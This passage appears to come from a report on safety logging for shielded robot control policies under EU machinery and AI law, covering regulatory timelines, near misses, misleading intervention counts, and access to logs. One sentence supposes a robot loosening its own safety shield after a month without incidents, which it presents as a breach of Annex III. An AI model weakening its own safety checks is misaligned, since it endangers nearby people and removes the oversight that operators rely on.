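It is unclear how these duties apply to a shielded VLA. In the first duty, "intervention" means someone accessing or changing the software. It may mean the same in the second, which would then not cover a shield clipping an action. The third fits a shield's decisions better, but a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't apply to a VLA whose weights no longer change, because such a VLA is not self-evolving. Keeping both kinds of record is the cautious choice. At the data rate above, a year of shield decisions takes up about 630 gigabytes.

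The AI Act requires logs for broader purposes than the Machinery Regulation does. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help identify risks and monitor the system after sale. The Machinery Regulation requires its five-year and one-year records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so a manufacturer could meet those logging duties without studying the logs.

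In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on EUR-Lex, removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act, including Article 12. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, covering record-keeping, log retention, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
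| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with the logging duties above |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for sensitive uses such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in products still directly covered, such as medical devices, and the latest date for the new machinery requirements |

For up to 18 months, a factory robot may have to keep logs under the Machinery Regulation without being subject to the AI Act's incident-reporting duty or an equivalent in machinery law. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own. One draft, *prEN 18229-1*, has clauses on which events to log and on storage, protection and privacy.

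In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change because it spares manufacturers a double assessment, which the association says would cost a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that machinery should have stayed under the Act's strict requirements because failures of AI safety components can kill workers. How much protection workers lose depends mainly on what the Commission writes into Annex III.

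### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event in which a safety measure failed or barely worked but nobody was harmed. Near misses are worth studying because they are much more common than injuries. Winfield and colleagues note that the English health service receives more than 2 million safety reports a year, of which about 50,000, or about one in 40, involve moderate to severe harm or death.

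An engineer could search a robot's log for moments when the arm entered a safety margin despite the shield, or for places where the shield repeatedly clipped the robot's actions. If most of the clipping at one shelf happens late in the afternoon, low sunlight may be interfering with the camera.

Such records can also help engineers retune thresholds, as test recoveries did for the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. But once a robot's shield has changed an action, nobody can observe what the original would have done. Engineers have to estimate this in a simulator, which may not match the real scene.

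Operator corrections can serve as new training data. If a policy stalls beside a milk carton and an operator steers the gripper around it, the recording shows a good action in the kind of state where the policy failed. Huang and colleagues' results with varied demonstrations suggest that training on such recordings could help, but they recorded their demonstrations specially rather than taking them from operator corrections.

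The log must record whether the policy, the shield or a person chose each action. If a shield holds the arm still for five seconds while someone reaches across the table, a log kept at 20 hertz gains 100 examples of not moving. A policy trained on them without that label may learn to stall even when the table is clear.

Engineers should test any new threshold or policy away from people before installing it. Annex III forbids the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules, including during learning, if the change could create a hazard. A robot that loosened its own shield after a month without incidents could break this rule.

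### Why a falling intervention count can mislead

A shield that intervenes less often may be facing fewer hazards, or it may be missing more of them. Let $H$ be the number of dangerous actions the policy proposes and $q$ the share that the shield catches. Ignoring false alarms, the log contains $qH$ interventions, while $(1-q)H$ dangerous actions get through. In this invented example, the robot works the same number of hours each month:

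| | Dangerous actions | Share caught | Interventions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Next month, better policy | 250 | 80% | 200 | 50 |
| Next month, dirty camera | 500 | 40% | 200 | 300 |

The intervention count halves in both versions of the next month, but missed dangers halve in one and triple in the other. The count can also fall because the robot worked fewer hours, did easier tasks or had a less sensitive threshold.

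To judge whether a robot has become safer, engineers need evidence that does not depend on its shield. Force sensors can reveal unexpected contact, and staff can report damage. Regular tests with a known obstacle can show whether the shield still detects it. If interventions per hour and unexpected contacts both fall while detection in these tests stays constant, the robot has probably become safer.

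### Access, privacy and trade secrets

An injured person has the strongest claim to see the record, because it may be the only evidence of why the arm moved. Investigators need the original data to check the manufacturer's account, and regulators need records from many robots to notice a shared fault. However, the record-keeping rules in Annex III provide only for requests from national authorities, so an injured person would need another legal route to the record.

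One reason to restrict access to logs comes from aviation, where investigators keep safety inquiries separate from decisions about blame so that staff can speak openly. Winfield and colleagues note that information from major accident investigations may not be used as a basis for punishment or legal claims. This protection makes more sense for witness interviews than for a robot's log, because a recorder captures the same data whether or not it might be used in court. A company might choose to record less, though, which is a good reason for the law to set a minimum record.

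Privacy is harder to reconcile with investigation. The log from the elderly woman's home shows where she and other people were over 24 hours. Blurring or deleting images would protect her visitors but could remove the evidence. If an object detector missed a glass, the glass won't appear in the numerical log, and only the image can show that it was there. A robot could keep encrypted images in the home for a limited time and release only the clip around an incident.

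Workplace safety logs could also show how quickly a particular operator answers calls or how often someone walks too close to the arm. If employers used this data for discipline, workers might hesitate to press the emergency stop or report a near miss. Employers can look for hazards using counts by location and task, without names or video, though an investigator may need the names after an injury.

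Manufacturers can reasonably object to releasing months of images and actions, because a competitor could train a policy on them. The objection is much weaker for a single incident. A thirty-second log at 20 hertz contains 600 decisions, too few to copy a general-purpose policy, and it does not have to include the network's weights. Article 49 of the Machinery Regulation already requires authorities to keep personal data and trade secrets confidential, except that trade secrets may be disclosed when this is in the public interest. An independent investigator under a similar duty could examine the full record and give the injured person the relevant clip, the shield's decision and an explanation.
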